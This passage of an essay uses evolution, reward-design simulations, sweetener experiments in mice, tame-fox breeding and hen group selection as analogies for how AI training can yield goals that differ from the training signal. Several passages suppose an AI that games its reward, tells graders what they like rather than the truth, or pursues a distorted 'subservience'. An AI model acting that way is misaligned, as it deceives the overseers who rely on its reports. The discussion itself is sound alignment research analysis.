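Fitness depends only on hunger, but the best reward also responds to thirst. When a hungry agent drinks, its reward immediately improves by 0.04 a step. Thirst takes about ten steps on average to return, so a drink adds roughly 0.4 in total, not much less than a meal. A fitness-based reward doesn't change when the agent drinks, so the agent can learn the value of water only by working backwards from the food, one step of the route at a time, just as value spread from the puppy's biscuit to its owner's call.

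Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, and fitness peaked when that penalty was 0.04. With larger penalties, agents could go without thirst for much more of their lives, but they spent so much effort on water that they ate too little. So a drive for something other than fitness had to be the right strength as well as the right kind. The researchers had decided in advance that rewards could depend only on hunger and thirst, so the search could show that thirst mattered but not whether some third drive would have worked even better.

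The experiment also shows a division of labour between reward and learning. The best reward included water, which was useful in every world, but each agent had to learn where the water was because its location varied.

Other details of the reward mattered so little in this world that selection would hardly have determined them. Thirsty agents could not eat, so an agent could be thirsty but not hungry only if thirst returned just as it ate, which happened after one meal in ten. The reward was 1.0 in that state and 0.5 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty. The agent could not control whether thirst returned, so only the average reward for a meal mattered, which was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55. A reward function that gave −1 when the agent was thirsty but not hungry and 0.72 when it was neither would have about the same average, so agents with either reward should behave alike, apart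 from some noise in their learning.

Suppose the world then changes so that thirsty agents can eat. An agent with the first reward gets 1.0 for every meal it eats while thirsty, so it will learn to ignore the water and stay by the food, which is best for its fitness. An agent with the second reward gets −1 for every such meal, so it will keep going back and forth between the food and the water. Both agents follow their own rewards. Selection in the old world could not favor one reward over the other, so it is a matter of luck whether the agents it produced do well in the new world.

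*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) is about worlds that keep changing. It starts from the observation that creatures evolving alongside one another change what each of them needs to do to survive.

### Play before there is anything to eat

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues found that a reward for something like play, which is not a bodily need like thirst, could also raise fitness. They replaced the food and water with two boxes. To eat, an agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so an agent could not gain any fitness during that time.

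The best of the 54,000 reward functions they tried made opening a box slightly rewarding compared with the other things a hungry agent could do. Agents with this reward spent their youth running between the boxes and opening them, so they were ready to eat when food arrived. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning when the food arrived. Some other rewards produced even more box-opening, but the agents didn't take the time to eat.

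The reward that was best for fitness over the agent's whole life also produced its apparently pointless play in the first half. An observer who saw only that half might wrongly conclude that the agent had drifted away from fitness.

### What happens as the learner's limits are lifted

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) proposed the general explanation that extra rewards compensate for a learner's limits. They argued that someone designing a limited agent may get better results by giving it a goal that differs from the designer's own.

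In their first experiment, a simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Each time the bird ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird could see where the worm was, but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm was further away than that, none of the bird's plans led to a reward, so it moved at random.

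Sorg and colleagues let the reward include a bonus for actions that the bird had not recently taken in its current location. The bonus made the bird explore systematically until the worm was close enough for it to plan a route there. At some planning depths, the bonus helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead. It made no difference to a bird that could not plan at all, because that bird moved at random whatever its reward. It also made no difference to a bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead, because that bird could plan a route to a worm from anywhere, so no reward could improve on one for eating worms.

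A second experiment removed a different ability. The bird could now plan as far ahead as it liked, but it couldn't see the worm until it stood on the same square, and it kept no record of which corridors it had just found empty. These were the results:

| Bird | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating worms | about 116,000 |
| Moving at random | about 167 |
| Best reward found | about 13 |
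| Remembers where it has looked | about 9 |

This simulated bird did far worse when rewarded for exactly what the designer wanted than when left to wander. The best reward weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limits would never need a reward different from its designer's goal. They did not prove this, and their examples are small. If they are right, fitness would be a perfectly good reward for a creature that had unlimited foresight and memory and could detect fitness, but every real animal falls far short of that.

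The experimenters searched for a new reward at each planning depth, so their results don't show that a creature loses its extra drives as it becomes more capable. If a bird with a strong taste for novelty, suited to planning three steps ahead, suddenly became able to plan eight, it would still have that taste but no longer need it. It might then leave the direct route to a worm to try something it hasn't done lately. Similarly, culture and technology have increased human abilities faster than selection could adjust human drives.

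### What a genome can specify

The simulations explain why a drive for fitness might be a poor choice. Selection may also have had no practical way to build one.

Part of the difficulty is the *genomic bottleneck*. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, that the human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections. Even if the whole genome described only the brain, it would have one bit for every 16,000 or so connections, so it cannot list their strengths. The genome has to specify general rules for growing a brain and changing it through experience, along with a limited number of built-in responses.

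In 2022, Alex Turner argued that the genome probably cannot make people want grandchildren or fear death by acting directly on those ideas, and his argument would apply even to a much larger genome. A person's idea of death is a pattern of connections that forms during childhood, and its details depend on the child's experiences. The genome is fixed at conception, so to attach fear to the idea, it would need instructions for finding a pattern that doesn't exist yet and that will differ in each brain. Researchers who can inspect every number in a trained neural network still struggle to locate its concepts, and the genome would have to encode a way of locating them before they formed. It can specify simple sensors, reflexes and rewards for things the body detects without learning, such as sugar on the tongue. A person's more abstract wants then have to come from learning.

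Turner's account goes further than the objection by Tooby and Cosmides that no organism can observe fitness. People today can understand fitness, but on this account their genes still have no way to connect that understanding to a reward.

However, genes can work indirectly. A newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees. This is nearly always its mother, so the duckling becomes attached to her even though the crude rule doesn't mention mothers. A built-in detector can thus pick out enough examples for a brain to learn the right concept and attach a motive to it. So the argument doesn't show that selection can't produce abstract motives, but it does suggest that selection produces them through cues that can go wrong, as when a duckling hatches in front of a person.

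### Selection compared with gradient descent

Developers train nearly all modern AI systems by *gradient descent*, which calculates how a small change to each of a network's parameters would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Natural selection involves no such calculation, but under certain conditions it has the same effect on average.

Suppose a genome is a single number, and each mutation is equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.1. The mutant competes with an unmutated sibling for one place in the next generation. If higher numbers are fitter, a mutant with a raised number might win 60 per cent of the time and one with a lowered number 40 per cent. The average change per generation is then ½ × 0.6 × 0.1 − ½ × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.01. If fitness rises twice as steeply, making the chances 70 and 30 per cent, the average change doubles to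 0.02. The population moves towards higher fitness in proportion to the slope of fitness, just as gradient descent moves towards lower error in proportion to the slope of the error.

With many genes instead of one, the equivalence requires these conditions:

- A fixed rule gives each genome its fitness, whatever rivals are doing and however the environment changes.
- The genome consists of a fixed number of quantities that vary continuously.
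- Mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction.
- Each generation has one parent and two offspring, the fitter of which is more likely to survive, and lineages never exchange genes.

The last condition can be relaxed to allow a large population, as long as genes eventually mix throughout it and it doesn't split into species. Real selection meets none of these conditions completely. The first fails most clearly, because fitness depends on what others do. In that respect, selection is more like training an AI against copies of itself.

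The equivalence covers how natural selection and gradient descent search, but leaves open what they search over. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), CuriousApe11, a user of the forum LessWrong, asked why people compare the two at all. Selection shaped the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules, which AI developers mostly choose themselves. Gradient descent changes the network that is then used. On this view, its biological counterpart is whatever changes the connections in one person's brain. Steven Byrnes, who studies brains with AI safety in mind, agreed that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its reward function. Similarly, selection in the simulations acted on r, while the agent's own learning produced its behaviour. Pope's objection that a forager and an office worker are separate training runs rests on the same difference.

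Byrnes noted that another school of thought, which he associated with Steven Pinker and with Tooby and Cosmides, gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. If they are right, the genome specifies more of the finished mind, and comparing evolved motives with an AI's learned goals makes more sense. The genome's size limits how much of the mind it can specify, but a few well-placed built-in responses might still have large effects.

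### How far the selection comparison still holds

These results mostly don't help the argument that evolution shows trained minds drift from their reward signal. A search that works very well should produce creatures that want food, water and novelty, because those wants lead limited learners to fitness. People would therefore probably lack a desire for fitness whether or not learned goals usually drift from the rewards that train them, so its absence is weak evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The hungry-thirsty agents pursued their reward competently, but that reward differed from the fitness function. In AI, this is more like a gap introduced when a developer chooses a reward than one introduced when a system learns from it.

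Gradient descent also avoids the particular obstacles that selection faced. It adjusts every parameter directly, and Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that it can learn more from a thousand batches of text than selection stores in genes over a thousand generations. It can also strengthen the influence of concepts that a language model has already learned, such as honesty, whereas no genome could do this for concepts that a brain has learned.

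This greater reach is not necessarily reassuring, because it extends equally to the concept of what graders like to hear. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection strongly favoured simple solutions because it had so few genes to work with, and that some of humanity's genuine friendliness resulted from this. Gradient descent has room for vastly many special cases, so they expect it to find different solutions even in the same environment.

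The weaker warning drawn from evolution, that training on a reward need not produce a goal of maximising it, also holds. Byrnes thinks evolution is a perfectly good example of this, though people who find the example too contentious can make the same point without it.

The comparison would be closer if AI systems did much more meta-learning, in which one training process shapes another learning process inside the system. Charlie Steiner, answering the same question, suggested that future systems may do this. The outer process would then play the role that selection played in the simulations. If the inner learner had limited foresight or memory, the outer process might do best by giving it rewards that differ from the score the developers chose. Those rewards might remain after the learner had outgrown the limits that made them useful.

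## Sweet taste, sugar and artificial sweeteners

The human liking for sweetness rewards something that usually helped fitness, like the reward for drinking water in the simulated grid. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use this liking to argue that nobody can tell from a mind's training what it will eventually want.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who have studied human evolution. The aliens know that taste buds evolved to seek out energy in the form of fat and sugar, and perhaps that people need salt. They might predict that people would enjoy bear fat covered with honey and salt flakes, but they wouldn't predict ice cream. People evolved to like sweetness because sweet food supplied energy, so sucralose, a sweetener without calories, would surprise the aliens even more. Yudkowsky and Soares expect similar surprises from AI. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything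 Changes, All Value Dies?*, quotes their warning that an AI trained to be subservient may end up "inventing its own sucralose version of subservience" if it ever has the power to do so.

The argument has the same form as the one about contraception, but it is easier to test because experimenters can separate sweetness from nutrition and observe which one an animal learns to pursue.

### Could anyone have predicted ice cream?

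Yudkowsky's earlier version of the example, in the Read the Sequences collection, relied on the claim that ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate. A reader pointed out that this is false. Ice cream is roughly 20 per cent sugar and 10 per cent fat. Honey is 82 per cent sugar, so an equal mixture of honey and animal fat, which our ancestors could have made, is 41 per cent sugar and 50 per cent fat. Yudkowsky conceded the point but thought it made the analogy stronger. If people prefer ice cream to a richer mixture, their preference must depend on details such as the cold, which would be very hard to guess. One speculative explanation is that people reject food that tastes too sweet, and that cold dulls the sweetness enough for them to accept the sugar.

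The aliens' prediction about bear fat was also a guess until a blogger tested it. *And it was surprisingly good* describes how the blogger served rendered bear fat with honey and salt flakes at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers. About ten people came and six filled in a survey. Bear fat and ice cream both averaged 8.5 out of 10. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one rated them equally. The respondents were volunteers with a taste for odd food, and they rated the ice cream from memory, so the survey can't show what most people would like. But the aliens do seem to have predicted a food that people can enjoy.

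A sceptic asked why, in that case, no supermarket sells it. Others answered that cows are much easier to farm than bears, raw bear meat carries parasites, and people digest cream more easily than pure fat. One commenter thought the aliens could have worked out most of this in five minutes. Another replied that this is easy to say in hindsight, and that the aliens would need to know a great deal about farming, digestion and the local animals, probably more than anyone knows about the circumstances of a future AI.

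Falk Lieder, replying to Hanson, argued that the general kinds of modern tastes were predictable. Any animal with limited abilities needs detectors for useful steps towards survival, such as finding energy. Each detector can check only a few features, and selection will have tuned it to the distinctions that mattered in the past. A new object that shares those features will set it off. Erich Grunewald thought this explained ice cream, sucralose and contraception but not poetry, chess or monasticism. He suggested that developers might be able to use Lieder's account to predict that failures will occur, but not which ones.

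Someone who knew that the tongue recognises certain molecules and doesn't measure energy could predict that some calorie-free substance would taste sweet, and could look for one, without knowing that chemists would one day make sucralose. They would also expect the errors to stay within limits. The Effective Altruism Forum post *review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* makes this point with the example that humans like ice cream but not jet fuel. Sweeteners therefore better support the claim that the details are hard to foresee than the claim that anything might happen. Whether a prediction without those details is enough depends on what developers need it for. They would need the details if they had to guarantee in advance that none of the errors would be dangerous.

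### What mice learn after swallowing

Parts of the body other than the tongue also detect sugar. In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues reported that mice that could not taste sweetness still learned to prefer sugar. The mice lacked a working gene for TRPM5, a channel that taste cells need to signal sweet, bitter and savoury tastes.

*The Insular Cortex Controls Food Preferences Independently of Taste Receptor Signaling* (Oliveira-Maia, de Araujo and colleagues, 2012) describes an adapted version of the experiment. The researchers kept each mouse without food and water for 20 to 22 hours before a session and noted which side of the cage it preferred to drink from. They then put water on that side and sucrose (table sugar) on the other. For six days the mouse had one bottle for half an hour a day, alternating between water and sucrose. In a ten-minute test with both bottles, the mice as a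 group then preferred sucrose significantly more than before, and five out of seven licked it more often than water. In the 2008 work, sucrose had also released dopamine in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward. With sucralose, the researchers found neither the preference nor the dopamine release.

The effect is clearer when sugar and sweetener compete directly. In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, mice that could not taste sweetness received sucrose on one side and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two groups of these mice later chose the sucrose side 70 and 79 per cent of the time. Mice that also lacked certain neurons in the hypothalamus chose it 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance.

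Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, offered nine normal mice a glucose solution and a solution of the sweetener acesulfame K, at strengths that mice find about equally attractive. At first the mice drank both at similar rates. Their preference changed markedly within 24 hours, and by 48 hours they drank almost only glucose. Mice that could not taste sweetness made the same switch.

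To find out what the mice had detected, the researchers tried other substances in place of glucose. One was a glucose analogue, a molecule similar enough to glucose for the gut's main glucose transporter to accept it, although the body can't use it for energy. Another was fructose, a sugar that supplies energy but isn't accepted by this transporter.

| Offered against the sweetener | Supplies energy | Accepted by the gut's glucose transporter | Mice come to prefer it |
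|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | yes | yes | yes |
| Glucose analogue | no | yes | yes |
| Fructose | yes | no | no |

The preference matches the third column. The gut's sensor detects sugar more reliably than the tongue does, since acesulfame K has no effect on it. But the sensor still responds to a molecule rather than to energy.

Tan and colleagues traced the signal along the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem. When they put glucose directly into the intestine, brainstem neurons responded, and cutting the nerve stopped the response. They then used a toxin to silence the brainstem neurons that sugar activates. Six mice treated this way still preferred both glucose and the sweetener to water, so they could still taste and like sweetness, but they never came to prefer glucose to the sweetener. The signal's exact route is less certain than the learning itself, because several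 earlier teams cut the vagus below the diaphragm and found that animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose, according to the review *Learning of food preferences*.

Fat has a similar effect. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, mice at first preferred a sweetener to a fat emulsion, but within 48 hours they drank almost nothing but the fat. They also came to prefer fat to sugar with equal calories, so something other than calories must have attracted them. Ice cream contains both sugar and fat, so it presumably triggers the gut's response to each.

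Taste still motivates eating apart from the nutrition it signals. Beeler, McCutcheon and Cao (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that sweetness alone made animals prefer a food and eat more of it, although it reinforced behaviour much less well than sucrose. Taste can also drive overeating. In *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain*, normal female mice on a high-fat diet ate 16 kilocalories a day, and 18 when they could also eat chocolate. Mice without TRPM5 ate 13 kilocalories a day with or without chocolate, and ate a third as much chocolate as the normal mice.

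A mouse's innate reward for food therefore has at least two parts, a quick one from the tongue and a slower one from the gut. The slower one can correct what the animal learns from the quick one. It is uncertain how far this applies to people. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the rodent experiments do not establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

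### Two weeks of processed food

Experimenters have also measured what people eat in a new food environment. In a trial published in 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health had ten men and ten women live on a research ward for 28 days. They were given ultra-processed food (industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals) for two weeks and unprocessed food for two weeks, in random order. According to *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, the portions contained twice as much energy as each person was estimated to need, and the two menus matched in calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre.

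People could eat as much or as little as they liked. *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that they ate an average of 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. All of the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat. They gained 0.9 kilograms during the two weeks of ultra-processed food and lost 0.9 kilograms during the two weeks of unprocessed food.

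The simplest version of the ice cream story, that people overeat because modern food is sweeter, fattier and nicer than anything their ancestors had, can't explain this. The two menus offered the same amounts of sugar and fat, and, as *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* notes, the participants rated them equally pleasant. Something else about the food raised their intake. One candidate is the amount of energy in each mouthful. The researchers included drinks when they matched the menus for energy density, so the solid food could still have differed.

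Two weeks is also too short to tell whether people would eventually have adjusted. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* summarises a later British trial in which 55 people followed official dietary guidelines for eight weeks on each type of food. They lost weight on both, about 2 per cent on minimally processed food and 1 per cent on ultra-processed food. So ultra-processed food did less harm when the diet followed nutritional guidelines, though it still gave the worse result.

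### Beetles on bottles, mayflies on solar panels

Biologists call an object a *supernormal stimulus* if it triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural target does. If the response now causes the animal to die or lose its offspring, they call the situation an *evolutionary trap*.

The best-known example comes from Western Australia, where Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles. The glass near the base had rows of small bumps that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do. Gwynne and Rentz (1983) put four bottles on open ground, and two had attracted males within half an hour. The males stayed on the bottles until the researchers pulled them off, and one stayed even while ants were biting him.

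Gábor Horváth and colleagues (2010) measured more precisely how solar panels mislead egg-laying mayflies. Mayflies find the water they lay eggs in by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. Light reflected from water is typically 30 to 70 per cent polarised, but light reflected from a solar panel is almost completely polarised at certain angles. In field tests, mayflies and other insects that breed in water tried to lay eggs on the panels more often than on less polarising surfaces, including water. Dividing the panels into cells with white lines made them 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

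A mayfly cannot learn from this mistake, because it lives as an adult for a few days at most and nothing in that time reveals that its eggs will dry out. A male beetle might in principle learn from failing to mate, but the ones on the bottles showed no sign of doing so.

Animals can learn to avoid a harmful food if it makes them feel ill and they survive eating it. Northern quolls, small marsupial predators, often die when they attack cane toads, a poisonous species that people introduced to Australia. Stephanie O'Donnell, Jonathan Webb and Richard Shine (2010) fed young quolls a dead toad that was too small to kill them and contained a drug that causes nausea. After release, these quolls survived longer than untrained ones. Quolls innately dislike nausea, so the researchers only had to make sure that the quolls felt it before they met a toad big enough to kill them.

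### A faulty reward or a drifting goal

The mice that switched from acesulfame K to glucose also corrected an error through learning. But the same process led other mice to prefer the glucose analogue, which gave them no energy, and left them with no preference for fructose, which would have given them energy. More time with the analogue would not have corrected this, because the mice had accurately learned what activated the gut sensor that produced the reward.

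A person with a weakness for ice cream is also following an innate reward, one that was a better guide to health when sugar was scarce. Tan and colleagues note that the average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and now eats more than 100. Pope, who treats each person's life as a separate training run, objected that people who like ice cream learned to like it by eating it, so the example doesn't show a learner departing from its reward.

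In AI training, this most resembles a badly chosen reward, like the one that taught the simulated claw to hover in front of the camera. A person who wants to stay healthy is in the designer's position, and their palate keeps rewarding them for eating the wrong food. The same facts still count as drift if we compare natural selection to training, but the results from the simulated creatures give reasons to doubt that evolved tastes are much like the goals a network learns.

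One way to tell the two failures apart is to put a trained system in new conditions and see how well it scores on its original reward. The agent that hoarded keys it couldn't use scored badly, so more training in the new conditions should have corrected it. The ice cream eater scores very well, so more experience of ice cream will strengthen the habit, and the remedy is to change the reward or the food on offer. A developer who mistook a faulty reward for a drifting goal might train the system more and make the problem worse.

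Sucralose is not a clear example of either failure. Someone with more than enough food who switches from sugar to a sweetener avoids energy they don't need, which may well be good for them. But they can switch only because people learned to manufacture substances that trigger one of their own reward detectors. A more capable AI would similarly have more ways to produce whatever its training had rewarded. Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument add that explaining such failures afterwards in terms of reward is not enough, because developers have to foresee them to prevent them.

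Developers could add a slower check on results to a quick check on appearances, much as the gut supplements taste. For example, they might reward a programming system partly for code that looks right to a reviewer and partly for code that still works a month later. The later check would detect code that only looked good, as the gut distinguishes acesulfame K from sugar, but it would miss code that failed after that month, much as the gut responds to the glucose analogue as if it were glucose.

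## Animals bred for tameness and for yield

An animal breeder has an aim, looks at every generation and can change the rule for choosing parents, whereas nobody monitored or corrected natural selection. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this makes breeding a better analogy than natural selection for AI training, which developers can also shape deliberately. He thought the breeding analogy pointed to a different and much more tentative conclusion. He thought humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully and continuously, he thought it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

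A related argument is that AI developers can take precautions that were absent from evolution. If they want an AI to care about something, they can train it in situations where pursuing that thing requires different behavior from pursuing other possible goals, as the puppy's owner could by changing her jacket. They can also include situations where the AI seems to be unobserved, and try to find out what it is thinking.

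Nobody has bred people for friendliness, but Soviet geneticists did breed foxes for it.

### Forty years of tame foxes

Dmitry Belyaev began the experiment in 1959 with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the tests his team in Novosibirsk used to choose the parents of each generation. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team tested each pup in a cage and in an enclosure, where it could approach either the person or another pup. They repeated the tests monthly until the pup was six or seven months old.

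The team then sorted the foxes into three classes. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes tolerated handling, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined at people. By the sixth generation the team had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. In later years the team let no more than about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females breed. The team did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would come from their genes.

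| Generation | Share of pups in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 6th | 2% |
| 7th | 10% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th | 70–80% |

The sixth-generation figure comes from Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, the seventh-generation figure from Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog*, and the rest from Trut.

Breeders predict a trait's gain per generation, R, with the equation R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average and h² is the fraction of that advantage their offspring inherit. Trut's team swapped newborns and transplanted embryos between mothers of different temperaments, and estimated that about 35 per cent of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions was genetic. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5 per cent of males are on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean and the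 top 20 per cent of females about 1.4, which average to an S of roughly 1.7 standard deviations. With h² at 0.35, the gain is 0.6 standard deviations per generation. Even at half that rate, ten generations would make the average fox tamer than nearly all the founders.

Selection also changed how the foxes developed. Ordinary fox pups begin to show fear of unfamiliar things at six weeks, but the selected pups began at nine weeks or later, which gave them more time to form attachments to people. After 12 generations, the selected foxes' stress hormone levels were just over half those of a control group, and by the 30th generation they had halved again. Selection may therefore have worked partly by changing what the pups could learn, as it did in the simulated creatures by setting their rewards.

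### Floppy ears and Canadian ancestors

Belyaev predicted that selection for tameness alone would produce other traits common in domestic animals, such as white patches, floppy ears and curled tails. Trut reports that these began to appear in the eighth to tenth generations, though most remained rare. If he was right, training an AI for one kind of good behaviour might also change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

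In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) dispute this part of the story. They trace the foxes to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred them in captivity since the 1880s. A 1922 photograph shows the fur promoter Leo Frank holding one of these foxes, and in 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian fur-farm industry. The Canadian farmers had deliberately bred for white markings, and some of their adult foxes had floppy ears, so these traits existed long before Belyaev began.

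Lord and colleagues also compared how common the traits were in the Russian experiment. White patches appeared in 12 per cent of selected foxes and 1 per cent of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 and 1 per cent. Ears that were slow to stand up were almost equally rare in both groups, at 0.23 and 0.17 per cent. Lord and colleagues found no data showing that the tamer selected foxes were more likely to have these traits. Both populations descended from few animals, so chance alone could have produced even the large differences.

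Trut disputes the criticism. She told Science News that fewer than 10 per cent of the fur-farm foxes had been free of strong fear or aggression (*Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story we thought*). A reply to the criticism, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of its points about the foxes' origins but argues that its criteria for a domestication trait are too strict.

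The rise in tameness is undisputed, and Lord and colleagues attribute its speed to selection among genetic variants that the founders already carried. This may make the foxes a closer match for language models, which learn from internet text to imitate both kind and hostile characters before developers train them to behave more like the kind ones. If chance did spread the white patches, then a trait can become common in a breeding programme even though it neither helps the animals pass the test nor is linked to anything that does.

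### Hens that killed their cage-mates

Laying hens that share a cage sometimes peck one another to death, so farmers often trim their beaks. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an attempt to solve the problem by breeding. Starting in 1982 with White Leghorns, Muir housed the offspring of each father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. To be kept, a family had to do well in both survival and egg production, according to a companion paper on the hens' behaviour (Craig and Muir, 1996).

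| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within the year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per year for each hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, while the daily rate of laying kept rising by about 4 percentage points per generation. The last row is roughly the product of the two rows above it. Survival doubled and the rate of laying rose by less than a third, so most of the extra eggs came from better survival.

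By the sixth generation, the death rate of the selected hens in shared cages was about the same as that of unselected hens housed alone (9.1 per cent). Muir concluded that trimming their beaks might no longer be necessary. Because the unselected hens lived alone, the comparison can't show how many of them would have died in shared cages in those same years. Better care may explain some of the fall in deaths, though it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

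The obvious alternative is to breed from the hens that lay the most eggs, but this can make matters worse, because how many eggs a hen lays depends partly on her neighbours. Her yield can be written as

Pᵢ = Dᵢ + Σ Sⱼ, summed over her cage-mates j

where Dᵢ is the effect of her own traits on her own laying and Sⱼ is the effect of each cage-mate's traits on it. Choosing hens by P rewards a high D. It takes no account of what a hen does to others, because her own S appears only in their totals.

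Suppose four peaceful hens in a cage would lay 200 eggs each, and a bully lays 20 more by driving the others from the food but makes each of them lay 15 fewer. In a cage with one bully, she lays 220 and the others lay 185 each. In any mixed cage, a bully lays 35 more than a peaceful hen, so a breeder who picks the best individual layers will keep picking bullies. Once every hen is a bully, each lays 200 + 20 − 45 = 175. A breeder who compares whole cages will instead pick the peaceful ones. TekhneMakre's imaginary gene, which spread while it shrank the population, worked the same way.

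The farmer wants eggs from the whole barn, so counting each hen's eggs separately is a poor reward signal, like the camera view that let the simulated claw fake a grasp. Muir's remedy was to change the signal. Developers who train several AI agents to work together must also choose whether to score each agent or the group.

Commercial breeders now check for many such problems, which is the course correction Christiano had in mind. In WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments*, a breeder named O'Sullivan explains that hens can react badly to strangers and still have perfect plumage, a sign that their cage-mates don't peck them. Doing well on one behavioural trait doesn't guarantee doing well on another, so breeders measure several. They also raise related birds on different farms and in different kinds of housing, because only some families behave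 much the same everywhere.

### The tiger's coat

In an online discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, someone asked how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the book's authors work, would answer Christiano. A staff member replied in a personal capacity that selection controls only the traits it acts on and leaves others free to vary, and gave the colour of tigers as an example. A tiger's bright orange coat is conspicuous to humans in a green forest, but the deer and antelope it hunts distinguish orange from green poorly, so the tiger needed only to be hard for them to see.

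The staff member argued that developers are in the position of the deer, because they select AIs that behave well on their tests without knowing what the tests miss. Dog breeders start with an animal whose body and mind they already know fairly well, and each generation can differ only a little from the last. Even so, they could not give pugs and bulldogs flat faces without also causing breathing problems. Modern AI systems are much stranger than dogs and can vary in far more ways.

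The foxes are another example. The Novosibirsk team selected for friendliness to humans, but when it tested pups in groups, they snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention, which the selection rule did not penalise. The essay *Are AIs Like Animals* mentions the foxes' increased cognitive abilities as another unintended result of breeding without understanding the mechanism.

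Breeders can see that a tiger is orange and could select against the colour if they disliked it. They can also see that pugs struggle to breathe, and could breed them with longer faces. The staff member's argument therefore depends on flaws that developers can't see, or don't recognise as flaws until it is too late. It is harder to say how common such flaws are, and the tiger example doesn't show this.

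### Simple solutions and dense feedback

The staff member illustrated the argument with a drawing in which a few lines stood for tests, and several odd shapes fitted them as well as the intended shape did. A critic in the same discussion objected that training is more likely to produce some of these shapes than others. Many different parameter settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours generally correspond to more settings than complicated ones. Gradient descent is therefore more likely to find a simple solution that fits the data, even though the network could represent a vast number of complicated ones.

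Infinitely many curves pass through the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), but a network that has seen those points and favours simplicity will probably double the next number too. We therefore can't learn much about how likely it is to go wrong by counting the other curves.

The critic didn't think this made AI safe, because the simplest solution might itself be bad. If human raters regularly prefer confident answers to correct ones, for instance, "give answers that raters like" may fit their ratings better than "tell the truth". On this view, the danger comes from choosing the wrong training data rather than from networks being inherently unpredictable. The staff member accepted that the preference for simplicity is real, but thought it too weak to solve the problem. The staff member also thought developers should have to show that they had tested everything that mattered.

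The critic also pointed out that developers can specify billions of examples of the output they want and breeders can't, and asked readers to imagine breeding a dog to speak perfect English. The Novosibirsk team bred about 45,000 foxes in 40 years. It takes two bits to record which of four classes a fox belongs to, so the classes of all 45,000 would fit in about 11 kilobytes, less than a short essay.

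*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* adds that a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent does not. Developers can also choose what to reward, whereas parents cannot choose what feels good to a child, which may include cruelty or cheating.

A model gets the densest feedback when it learns to predict text, because every word provides a correction. When developers later train it by reward, they may give a long piece of work a single score, which is closer to assigning a fox to a tameness class. In either case, more examples help determine the model's goal only if some of them distinguish the intended goal from the alternatives.

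### Outside the cage

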